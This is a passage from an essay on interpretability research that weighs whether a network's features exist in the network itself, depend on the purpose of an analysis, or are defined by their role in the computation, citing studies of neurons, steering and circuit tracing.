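The first of three possible answers is that the units already exist in the network, as in the theory of atomic features, or in Cammarata's claim that a network's own mechanisms are its building blocks. The best argument for this view is that the units do more than fit the data researchers used to identify them. Researchers can use descriptions of neurons to predict new firings and to help produce stronger ones. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, a result they could not have arranged.

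The finding about network size limits the claim. If a small network has one car neuron and a large one has twenty, no fixed list of car features applies to every network, though each network may have its own. Comparing networks trained from different random seeds would test the view further. If two equally accurate networks trained on the same data divided cars differently, one by make and the other by body shape, those units would reflect the particular network rather than cars or the data. Neurons would lose their special status if random mixtures of them were just as easy to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 study found this in the image models of its time.

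Williams and colleagues favour another answer, that the units depend on the purpose of the analysis. Similarly, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results.

The performance of neurons on practical tasks supports this view. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. No single kind of unit was best at both tasks. If one way of dividing a network into units were best for detection, steering, prediction and explanation, the appeal to purpose would explain very little. The appeal is also of limited help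 to an auditor looking for a problem nobody has thought of, because the auditor can't choose units to suit an unknown problem.

The remaining answer is that a feature counts as one because of its role in the computation. On this view, the two uses of the "John" neuron belong together because the network does the same thing with both. This also explains why *x* + *y* can be a single unit in a network that multiplies. A feature's role can also count against it. Researchers once believed that InceptionV1 stored a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons, for later neurons to read out. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now rejects this interpretation because no later neuron reads the combination.

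Defining features by their role handles nested concepts well. "Animal" is a feature if later layers use something that dogs, cats and horses share, and "dog" is one if they also use something specific to dogs. Both can be true of the same activation, so we don't need to choose between them.

But roles also need a rule for counting. The "John" neuron has one role if we count by its output and perhaps two if we count by the neurons that activate it. The tracing method matters too. Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits from the same model by estimating effects differently. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers don't yet have a clear account of what a circuit is, and that different definitions lead to very different predictions. If reasonable tracing methods disagreed about how to group a neuron's firings into modes, or if the firings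 varied smoothly without forming clusters, roles couldn't determine the number of features either. Researchers could test this now by tracing the same neurons with several methods and checking how often two firings that share a mode under one method also share a mode under the others.
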